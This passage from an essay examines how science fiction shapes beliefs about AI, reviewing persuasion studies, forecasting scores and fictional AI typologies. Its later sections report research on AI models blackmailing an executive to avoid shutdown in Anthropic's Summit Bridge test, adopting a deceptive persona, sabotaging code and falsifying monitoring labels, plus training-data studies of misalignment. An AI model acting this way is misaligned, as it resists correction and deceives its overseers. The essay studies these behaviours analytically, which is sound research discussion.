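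The effect can be smaller still. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies of 9,330 people and found an *r* of 0.063, which would make the last column about 54%. Stories in audio or video had a significant effect, while printed ones didn't. If this is also true outside health, the film *The Terminator* has probably changed more minds than the book *Golem XIV*, both in total and as a share of its audience.

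Yudkowsky had asked how much havoc a two-hour film might cause. Judging from these averages, it changes most people's beliefs slightly. But people usually see many films about dangerous machines and few about helpful ones, and studies of a single story can't show whether these small changes add up.

### Killer robots and friendly ones

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) ran a survey experiment on attitudes to weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, which campaigners call "killer robots". People who had seen a larger number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. The link appeared to be stronger when the survey reminded people of popular culture before asking for their opinion.

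Young and Carpenter randomly assigned who got the reminder, but they couldn't assign who had watched the films. The reminder therefore shows the effect of having films in mind, while the link with past viewing could have other causes. For example, people who worry about armed machines may be more likely to watch films about them. The survey also doesn't show whether the opposition is mistaken, since many people oppose such weapons for reasons unrelated to *The Terminator*.

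In another study, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2016) asked 379 older adults, with an average age of about 66, which robots they remembered from films and other media. Those who remembered more robots were less anxious about them. People also had more positive attitudes if the robots they remembered looked human or had made them feel sympathy. Because this was a survey, people who liked robots may simply have remembered more of them. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that Hollywood has simply taught people to fear machines.

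In a small experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015), 75 people met a humanlike robot after reading a short science fiction story about it, a factual text, or nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie. Mara and Appel suggest that the story helped people make sense of something that was neither a person nor an ordinary machine.

A campaigner against autonomous weapons could cite the first result to argue for frightening films, and a company that sells care robots could cite the third to argue for heartwarming stories. But neither result is evidence about whether the weapons or the care robots are safe. The story would presumably have made the robot in the experiment seem less eerie even if the robot had been badly designed and likely to fall on people.

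### Does reading fiction make people better at reading minds?

Novels might also help people think about AI by training them to work out what others think and want. That skill might make readers better at understanding unfamiliar minds, regardless of what facts they take from the novels.

In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in *Science* that reading a short piece of literary fiction improved theory of mind, the ability to understand other people. Over five experiments, people read literary fiction, popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing, then took tests of this ability. In the main test, they looked at photographs of eyes and chose the word that best described what the person was feeling. Readers of literary fiction did better, and newspapers around the world reported the result.

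Other researchers had trouble getting the same result. In 2016 Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues combined the work of three research groups, with 792 participants in all, and found no benefit from reading a single literary passage. People who had read a lot of fiction over their lives did score higher, but they may have been more interested in other people to begin with. In 2018 a large team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Kidd and Castano's was one of the eight that did not replicate.

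There may still be a small effect. In 2018, David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 experiments and found that reading fiction raised scores on tests of social understanding by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. By the measure used above for persuasion, a fiction reader would outscore a non-reader about 54% of the time. This average comes mostly from brief exposures, so it is weak evidence about the effect of reading novels over a lifetime.

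Even a large effect would have been hard to apply to AI, because the main test measures how well people recognise emotions in photographs of human eyes. HAL has a single, unchanging red lens, and a chatbot has no face. A reader who got better at recognising embarrassment in a photograph might be no better at guessing why 1,200 agents believed in an examiner.

Science fiction might even be worse for readers than other fiction. Chris Gavaler and Dan Johnson divided about 150 people into two groups and gave each group a different version of a passage of about 1,000 words. According to Fenton-Hathaway, who writes about literature and medicine, the versions were nearly identical except for words that described the setting, such as "airlock" instead of "door" and "space station mess hall" instead of "diner". People who read the science fiction version thought it was worse, understood it less well,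 and were less able to work out what the characters felt. Gavaler's explanation was that they read it carelessly because they expected a simpler story. He titled his blog post about the study "Science Fiction Makes You Stupid", but admitted that the title was flashier than the findings.

Several people objected that replacing a door with an airlock doesn't make a story science fiction. The poorer reading may also have occurred simply because unfamiliar words are harder to read. In their 2019 follow-up, Gavaler and Johnson dealt with this by changing a single word, so that a figure behind a bar was the narrator's robot instead of the narrator's daughter. The poorer reading didn't reappear. They concluded that the quality of the text matters more than what readers expect of the genre. This makes it hard to argue that science fiction itself makes people think less as they read, though a reader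 who despises the genre may still not try very hard.

### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

The experiments on oceans and seat belts could measure accuracy, because those questions have known answers. Most of the research on attitudes measured only whether people's views moved towards the story's. *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment* sorts results into beliefs, attitudes, priorities, norms, intentions and behaviour. A film could change all six for the better or for the worse, and the results would look the same. Critch's informal trial had the same problem.

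A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts, now called the Brier score. The score for one forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all the questions. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who is certain and always wrong gets 1, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

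Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI agent will cause a serious data leak at a particular bank in the coming year, and a 20% chance that the maker of a certain household robot will recall it that year because it is so dangerous. She then reads a frightening novel about AI and raises both estimates to 60%. By the end of the year, the leak has happened but the recall hasn't.

| | Score before the novel | Score after the novel |
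|---|---|---|
| Data leak (happened) | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Robot recall (didn't happen) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.26 |

A questionnaire about attitudes would show only that the novel had made her more worried. Her Brier score fell, which means her forecasts improved overall. However, her forecast about the robot got worse, and she would have scored slightly better by saying 50% to both. If neither event had happened, her score would have risen from 0.04 to 0.36, and the novel would have seemed to harm her forecasting.

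Two forecasts are too few to judge whether a novel improves people's forecasts. A story that makes people more worried about everything will improve their scores in a disastrous year and worsen them in a quiet one. Researchers would need to ask many questions, including some about good outcomes, and randomly assign people to read the novel, a factual report on the same subject, or something unrelated. The factual report is needed because it might teach people just as much as the novel.

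The score also shows how much the film in the earlier example helps one viewer and harms another. If a disaster really has a 10% chance, a forecast of *p* will on average score worse than the best possible forecast by (*p* − 0.1)². A viewer who goes from 0 to 5% after watching the film reduces this gap from 0.01 to 0.0025, while one who goes from 10% to 40% increases it from 0 to 0.09.

Nobody can score a forecast about human extinction in this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast, and if it doesn't, a single outcome can't show whether 5% or 40% was the better estimate. Researchers would have to use smaller events that happen within a year or two and assume that people who forecast those well also have sensible views about the larger ones. That is a big assumption, but this method would be better than asking people how worried they feel.

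### Experiments on technology that doesn't exist

Scientists can turn a story into an experiment instead of testing its effect on readers. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose doing this systematically by putting participants in a simulation of a future technology, changing one feature at a time, and measuring what they do. This is a bit like turning Dennett's knobs, except that the researchers record the behaviour of many people instead of consulting their own intuitions.

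They want to do this because of the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows how it will affect society. By the time people know, they have built habits and institutions around it. If psychologists had simulated social media before it existed, they might have noticed that people compared themselves with others who seemed to be doing better, and governments could have thought about the problem earlier.

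In the best-known example, the Moral Machine, people around the world chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They made more than 40 million decisions. Related experiments found that people wanted driverless cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but would rather buy one that protected its passengers.

Some simulations go beyond a question on a screen and use virtual reality, mock phone apps, or people who secretly play the part of a machine. In one experiment, people took orders from a robot boss whose decisions came from experimenters watching through cameras. In other experiments, people played repeated games with computer agents in which both sides did better if they cooperated. People were less willing to cooperate with a benevolent machine than with a person, because they thought it was acceptable to exploit the machine. Such interactions seemed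 speculative about ten years ago, but companies now use AI agents to deal with customers.

Someone could test Critch's idea about speed in much the same way. Two people could negotiate over a sum of money, with one given a hundred minutes to think for every minute the other gets. The experimenters could then change the ratio to ten or a thousand and see how much the slower side loses. This would measure how much extra thinking time helps in a particular task, which the film of the station platform can't do.

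Rahwan and colleagues discuss the main objection to the method, which is that researchers have to guess the right technology first. About twenty years ago, researchers asked people in surveys how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds. Nanotechnology didn't develop in that direction, so the answers were of little use, however carefully the questions had been worded. An experiment can show how people react to a machine, but researchers still need evidence to choose which machine to simulate. Yudkowsky said people skip this kind of evidence when they start from *The Matrix*.

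Another difficulty is that society may change before the technology arrives, as when the Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. People may also be bad at predicting how they would feel in an unfamiliar future. If an experimenter leaves out details, some participants will fill the gaps with science fiction they know, so a participant in an experiment about a household AI could be reacting partly to HAL.

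Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that have at least a small prototype, and effects that appear quickly. They would avoid anything that changes the whole of society at once. Their example is a novel by Ada Palmer in which free supersonic flying cars cause nation states to collapse, which a short experiment could not simulate. For AI, they suggest studying narrower uses, such as a system that decides which patients a hospital treats first.

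This advice is sensible, but it excludes most of what Critch and Yudkowsky worry about. A machine that outperforms people at nearly everything has no small prototype, or at least none that everyone would agree on, and its effects would not be moderate. The method is most reliable for technologies that are nearly here, but people rely on stories mainly for more distant ones.

### Are science fiction readers better prepared?

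The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson thinks science fiction helps even when its predictions are wrong. He describes a reader who finishes one novel and expects the future to be like that, then finishes another and expects something else. After enough novels, the reader gets used to the idea that the future could go many ways. Robinson believes this leaves science fiction readers better prepared than other people for whatever happens.

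In *Kim Stanley Robinson on the Value of Science Fiction*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) doubts the claimed benefit of reading science fiction. He thinks the claim is plausible and could be tested, with difficulty, but he compares it to other attractive claims about what reading and study do for people. One is that studying ethics makes people behave better, but Schwitzgebel has repeatedly found that ethics professors behave about the same as other people from similar backgrounds. Another is that literary fiction makes people more empathetic. He wouldn't bet a large sum on that, and the failed replications suggest his caution is justified.

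He also worries that stories all push readers in the same direction. In science fiction, robots that talk fluently are nearly always conscious. This makes the plot more exciting, and a character who acts as if she has feelings but doesn't is very hard to portray, and almost impossible on film. Someone who has read a hundred such novels has read about many different futures, but hardly any in which a talking machine feels nothing.

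A reader replied to Schwitzgebel that Robinson was claiming only that science fiction widens the range of things people consider, not that it makes their picture accurate. Most people assume without much thought that current chatbots aren't conscious, so novels about conscious robots might make them less certain. Schwitzgebel agreed that this was a good point, but answered that any benefit would be luck, because the writers were responding to the needs of the story. Young people who already have AI companions might also be pushed too far toward believing that chatbots are conscious.

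The Brier score for a forecast with several possible outcomes is the sum of the squared errors for each outcome, so lower is better. Suppose there are three possible futures, A, B and C. A man with a single favourite story gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, while a woman who has read more widely gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. If C happens, he scores 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.9² = 1.46 and she scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.74. If A happens, he scores 0.06 and she scores 0.54. Keeping an open mind therefore helps most when people have no good reason for their favourite, and makes their forecasts worse when they do.

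Comparing science fiction readers with everyone else would not be enough, because people who like thinking about strange futures are probably more likely to read the books. Researchers would have to choose at random who reads them. The experiment would also have to last long enough for people to read many novels, because Robinson is describing a habit that forms over years, which a short passage like those Kidd and Castano used could not produce.

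## How fictional machines compare with the AI systems that exist

Robinson imagines a reader who, after a great many novels, stops expecting any one future. How well such reading prepares someone for real AI depends partly on the machines in the novels. People who argue about the subject usually cite the same few famous machines, so a larger sample is a better place to start.

In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) analysed 115 fictional AIs dating from 1912 to 2019. Critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction and fantasy writers helped them choose the AIs. Two experts scored each AI from 0 to 1 on features such as language ability, and the researchers used the scores to sort the AIs into four types.

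| Type | Number | Example | Language | Physical body | Network connection | Acts as part of a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: an artificial person | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Buddy: a vehicle or tool that works with people | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Infrastructure: a system that runs facilities or networks | 25 | Skynet | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
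| Machine: an inflexible device for one job | 18 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Only 18 of the 115 fictional AIs are inflexible devices. The sample averages about 0.77 for language and 0.73 for friendliness to humans, and even Skynet's type averages 0.82 for friendliness. These figures don't fit the idea that fiction is mostly about cold, hostile logic. But writers do strongly prefer AIs that have bodies (0.88) and act alone (acting as part of a crowd averages only 0.11).

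Osawa and colleagues suggest scoring real systems on the same features to find out which stories they resemble. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 for language, 1 for network connection and 0 for a body. If the three scores are treated as coordinates, the chatbot is 0.61 from the average infrastructure AI and more than 1.3 from the average of each other type. Infrastructure AIs, the closest type, make up about a fifth of the sample, and none is older than 1970. The first is in Shinichi Hoshi's "Voice Net", where an AI on the telephone network recommends things to people, much as websites do now.

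The sample shows the range of what writers have imagined better than what audiences usually see. When several AIs were alike, the researchers included only the original, so Astro Boy and his imitators would count once. All but eight of the works first appeared in Japan or the United States, and only seven were films.

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing each other. They hope for power over others but fear that the AI will turn against them. Only this last fear is about a robot uprising. A more recent analysis from the University of Tsukuba,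 *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, found AIs portrayed as tools, supporters, companions and sometimes equal partners.

### Before the superintelligence

In 2023 the computer scientist Donald Knuth complained that novelists had written for decades about what might happen once superintelligent machines existed. As far as he knew, none of them had realised that there would almost surely be an earlier period, when machines were "0.01% intelligent (say)" and millions of people could use them at almost no cost (quoted in Willison, 2023).

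At least one writer came close to describing the AI systems that exist. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), ordinary homes have a cheap networked machine called a logic that answers questions. A faulty one starts giving everybody whatever help they ask for, including help with crimes. One similar worry about chatbots is that they could do harm by being too helpful.

Knuth's complaint is still mostly right about the genre. Walton's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* describes how recent stories about AI often have a clear "before" and "after" a technological breakthrough. The machine becomes conscious, self-aware or properly intelligent, though writers rarely use these words consistently. Real systems became useful for one task after another while the public was already using them, so it is hard to say when such a breakthrough would have happened.

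Novelists may have had a good reason to skip this period. In 2016, a commenter on a blog post about science fiction compared writing a realistic story about everyday AI to writing the screenplay for *The Social Network*, the film about the founding of Facebook, in 1960. The commenter argued that even if the writer had foreseen everything, the audience would have been more confused than impressed.

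### A poor place to think?

Walton, a researcher at the University of Sussex, criticizes recent science fiction more broadly, concluding that it is generally a poor place to think about the ethics and politics of AI, or to explain the technology to the public. Most AI now comes from machine learning, in which engineers let a program adjust itself to large amounts of data instead of writing out its rules. Walton looked mainly at short stories from about the previous ten years and found that most ignored this. They were still about whether a machine can feel or fall in love, and whether our creations will rise up against us. Harms has also complained that few stories fit current technology.

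Some of Walton's examples are stories that borrow an idea from machine learning and get it wrong. Engineers call a model opaque because they can't easily find out from its billions of numbers why it gave a particular answer. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a scientist wants to open up the robot Klara's mind for a similar reason. But Klara narrates the book and often explains herself, so she is opaque only in the way another person is.

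In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four v. ORWELL" (2023), a language model contains the complete text of everything its makers gave it. Real models generally don't contain all the text they were trained on, although they can sometimes repeat passages word for word. Walton points out that many readers already have this false belief, so the story just confirms it. The experiments on the largest ocean suggest that readers with no opinion might pick it up too.

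Walton also objects that stories about uprisings distract people from harms that have no human equivalent, such as the energy data centres use or bias in automated decisions about people. An angry robot can't easily represent either of these harms. This is a good point about what such stories leave out, but people can worry about more than one thing, and Walton doesn't show that readers of robot stories worry less about bias.

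Walton discusses several exceptions. Ken Liu's "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) warns about machines that take shortcuts in their training data instead of learning what people wanted. The narrator of S. L. Huang's "Murder by Pixel" (2022) investigates a chatbot that persecutes people online. Peter Watts's "Malak" follows a military drone that turns on its own commanders without feeling anything. Watts repeatedly says that the drone isn't aware of itself, but he also writes that it hesitated or was distracted, and Walton thinks he can't quite stop readers from seeing a person. Heider and Simmel had similar trouble describing a cardboard triangle without making it sound like a person.

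Walton says these writers succeed despite their genre. That is hard to test without comparing science fiction with other sources. If one story in twenty gets machine learning right, that could be a good or a bad record, depending on how often newspaper articles and political speeches get it right.

The sceptical talk *Superintelligence* had already made a similar charge, that British and American science fiction almost never shows any humility about technology. It recommended Lem and other writers from eastern Europe. In *Frankenstein's Children*, Farrell (2016) replied that such humility is everywhere in English-language science fiction, and listed more than a dozen writers, from Ursula Le Guin to Octavia Butler. One of his examples is the door in Philip K. Dick's *Ubik* that demands money before it will open, which he thought was the best description he had read of how internet-connected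 household gadgets would turn out.

Most of Farrell's list concerns the limits of utopia, so it is a better answer to the talk than to Walton. The best counterexamples to Walton are in the comments. Farrell added Linda Nagata's *Red* series, in which the ambiguous villain is a machine learning process that nobody supervises. A reader suggested Charles Stross's *Rule 34*, whose AI is dangerous without being angry or wanting to be free. It keeps trying to do its job, but its idea of the job gradually expands. The same reader noted that the book didn't sell especially well, which may be why people still mention the Terminator instead.

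### Expectations and the record

The table below compares what the most famous stories lead people to expect with what had happened by late 2026, and lists stories that did better. On copying, it cites Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), which collected the lessons that films and television teach about AI. Oliver Wyman Forum's *What Sci-Fi Can Teach Us About AI* describes Ted Chiang's novella.

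| Expectation | Record | Hits | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is literal-minded and baffled by feelings | Chatbots write fluently and respond to people's emotions | Samantha in *Her*; most AIs of the human type | Osawa and colleagues; University of Tsukuba |
| It has a body | The most widely used systems are software | "Voice Net"; Skynet itself, though not its robots | Osawa and colleagues; Walton |
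| It is a single mind | Developers run many copies at once, as in the Bun translation and the Hugging Face attack | Samantha's simultaneous conversations; the lesson that AI can be copied, along with its faults | Sci-fi Interfaces; Sumner; Wijk and colleagues |
| It wakes up suddenly | The public has used partly competent systems for years | "A Logic Named Joe"; Chiang's "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010), in which people raise AIs like children | Willison; Walton; Oliver Wyman Forum |
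| It openly rebels | Systems have done harm while pursuing a task someone gave them | HAL; *Rule 34* | Farrell; Wijk and colleagues |

The famous stories miss something in every row, but other stories got each one roughly right. Fiction did worst at depicting copies. Osawa and colleagues suggest that people struggle to imagine an intelligence made up of many simpler ones. A crowd of identical agents also gives a novelist few characters to work with.

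The row about rebellion is the most disputed. HAL appears there as a hit because one of Farrell's readers described it as a design failure in which conflicting drives led to an unforeseen breakdown. Someone who remembers only the murders would call HAL a rebel. Real cases can be just as hard to classify, and they may not resemble Skynet's rebellion. In July 2026, Anthropic presented four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers.

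### Choosing the winners afterwards

A few hits are weak evidence that science fiction writers can foresee the future. Suppose writers have published a thousand stories about AI, and each had a 1% chance of correctly describing some feature of 2026. About ten would be right by luck, and the chance that none would be is only 1 in 23,000, so anyone who looks for a hit afterwards will almost certainly find one. The misses in the table are also weak evidence that writers can't foresee the future, because most come from famous films, and films become famous for being exciting rather than accurate.

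A fairer test would start with a list of stories compiled for another purpose, such as the older works in Osawa and colleagues' sample. Judges would score every story against the same facts, without knowing when it was written, and do the same for non-fiction forecasts from the same years. This would show whether novelists did better than the experts of their time. Without such a comparison, people can collect examples for either side. Daily Friend's *Sci-fi grokked AI when your grandpa was still young* (2026) argues that current debates about machine intelligence and consciousness are nothing new to science fiction. That is true, but writers can raise a question long before anyone knows the answer.

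Engineers also read science fiction, so a prediction may come true because someone liked the idea and built it. Osawa and colleagues mention a system called JackIn, which lets one person see from another's viewpoint and takes its name from a phrase in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. The company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners named itself iRobot after Asimov's book. Walton says some of these influences are "easily mistaken for prophecies fulfilled".

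### Stories in the training data

Language models have a more direct connection to science fiction because the stories are part of the text they learn from. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) argues that nobody can understand what kind of fiction a model writes without studying its training data. Some researchers think that understanding how a model behaves may also require studying that data.

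In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Alex Turner (2025) suggested that training a model to predict text about AIs with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals itself. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner, who works at Google DeepMind, noticed that real AI misbehaviour often matches what people had already described online. Those writers may have predicted it correctly, researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for, or the writing may have helped to cause it. Turner thought the mechanism was probably real but called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

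In a small experiment, researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German, even though the statements had only described this behavior. A model that learns from stories how AIs behave might act on those descriptions in the same way.

Something similar seems to have happened with Claude 4, though the source was safety research rather than science fiction. During training, it sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's experiments, probably because its training data included published transcripts of them.

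### Changing what a model learns about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL. The third learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs behaving badly, which made up about 1% of its data. The fourth had the same amount of invented text about AIs behaving well instead. The invented documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film summaries.

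The researchers then asked each version 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow either the developers' goals or, secretly, the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect would spread to situations the documents hadn't covered.

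| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI clearly made a difference, and adding examples of good AIs made a much larger one. Adding examples of bad AIs made the model only slightly worse, and had no effect in situations the documents hadn't covered. One explanation is that ordinary web text already contains so much about bad AIs that more makes little difference.

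A model that picked its answers at random would make the misaligned choice half the time. The 45% and 51% are close to this, so they could come from a model with no tendency either way, or from one that leans strongly towards good behaviour in some situations and bad behaviour in others. The results for the good examples are easier to interpret, because random guessing can't produce 9%.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the second stage of training, which turns them into assistants. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, the reverse of what the simple theory predicts. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for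 later training to correct. In other experiments, some ways of adding bad examples did leave the finished model worse.

The experiment can't show how much of this comes from fiction, because the researchers changed stories, news and research papers together. The models also chose between two written answers rather than taking actions.

### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

Anthropic has blamed fiction more directly. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the scenario. Claude Opus 4 monitors email at an invented company, Summit Bridge, where an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down. It finds out from his messages that he is having an affair.

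In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour away. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "most likely learned" it from science fiction. Anthropic's shorter public version, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that training on situations very like the test reduced blackmail but did not improve the model's behaviour in a separate set of tests. Training on stories about AIs behaving admirably did improve it, even though the stories were nothing like the tests, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

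This is good evidence that stories can influence a model, but it doesn't show that stories caused the blackmail. A treatment can work without reversing the original cause. For example, a person who learnt to lie at work might become more honest after reading a good novel, even though novels didn't cause the lying.

The test was also a story. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" that would make the risk vivid to people who had never thought about it. The affair, the threatened machine and the inbox full of secrets would suit a thriller. A model that has learned from many thrillers might continue the scene as a thriller would, but behave quite differently in an ordinary office. Someone could test this by keeping the threat of shutdown and the compromising secret but placing them among weeks of dull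 correspondence.

### Would it happen without the stories?

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that there are already thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones, so one more will make very little difference. If training on stories about bad AIs turns out to be a serious problem, the group would rather AI companies removed those stories from the training data than that everyone stopped discussing the danger. The group has an interest in this question, since its own scenario, *AI 2027*, is about AIs that deceive people.

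The experiment supports the forecasters on the first point. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about bad AIs, equivalent to 41,000 novels of 100,000 words each, and misaligned choices rose by at most six percentage points, so a single novel would make little difference. But the forecasters' argument doesn't apply to all the stories together, and removing most text about AI had a larger effect than adding text about bad AIs.

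A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article made a more basic objection. The writer thinks AIs behave badly in fiction, and would in reality, because bad behaviour can be a sensible way to achieve a goal. This is the instrumental convergence on Herd's list, and it would give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off even if it had never read a story about HAL. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored, a goal that doesn't require an example from fiction either.

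The version that learned from almost no text about AI still made the misaligned choice 31% of the time in one set of situations and 22% in the other. Stories about AI therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't prove that goals are the rest of it, because the remaining text was still full of people who lie, seize power and try to stay alive. Choosing between two answers is also a weak test of whether a model pursues goals. A better experiment would take two capable models, one trained with stories about AI and one without, reward both for finishing long tasks, and test whether they resist being switched off. If both resisted equally, the objection would look right.

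Until somebody does this, a model that acts like HAL is ambiguous evidence of foresight by HAL's writers. They may have understood why a machine with a mission would resist disconnection, or supplied part of the text from which a later machine learned to resist, or both. But training data can't explain every correct prediction in the table. Stories in the training data don't cause a model to run as thousands of copies, so Samantha's simultaneous conversations are better evidence of foresight than HAL's refusal to be disconnected.
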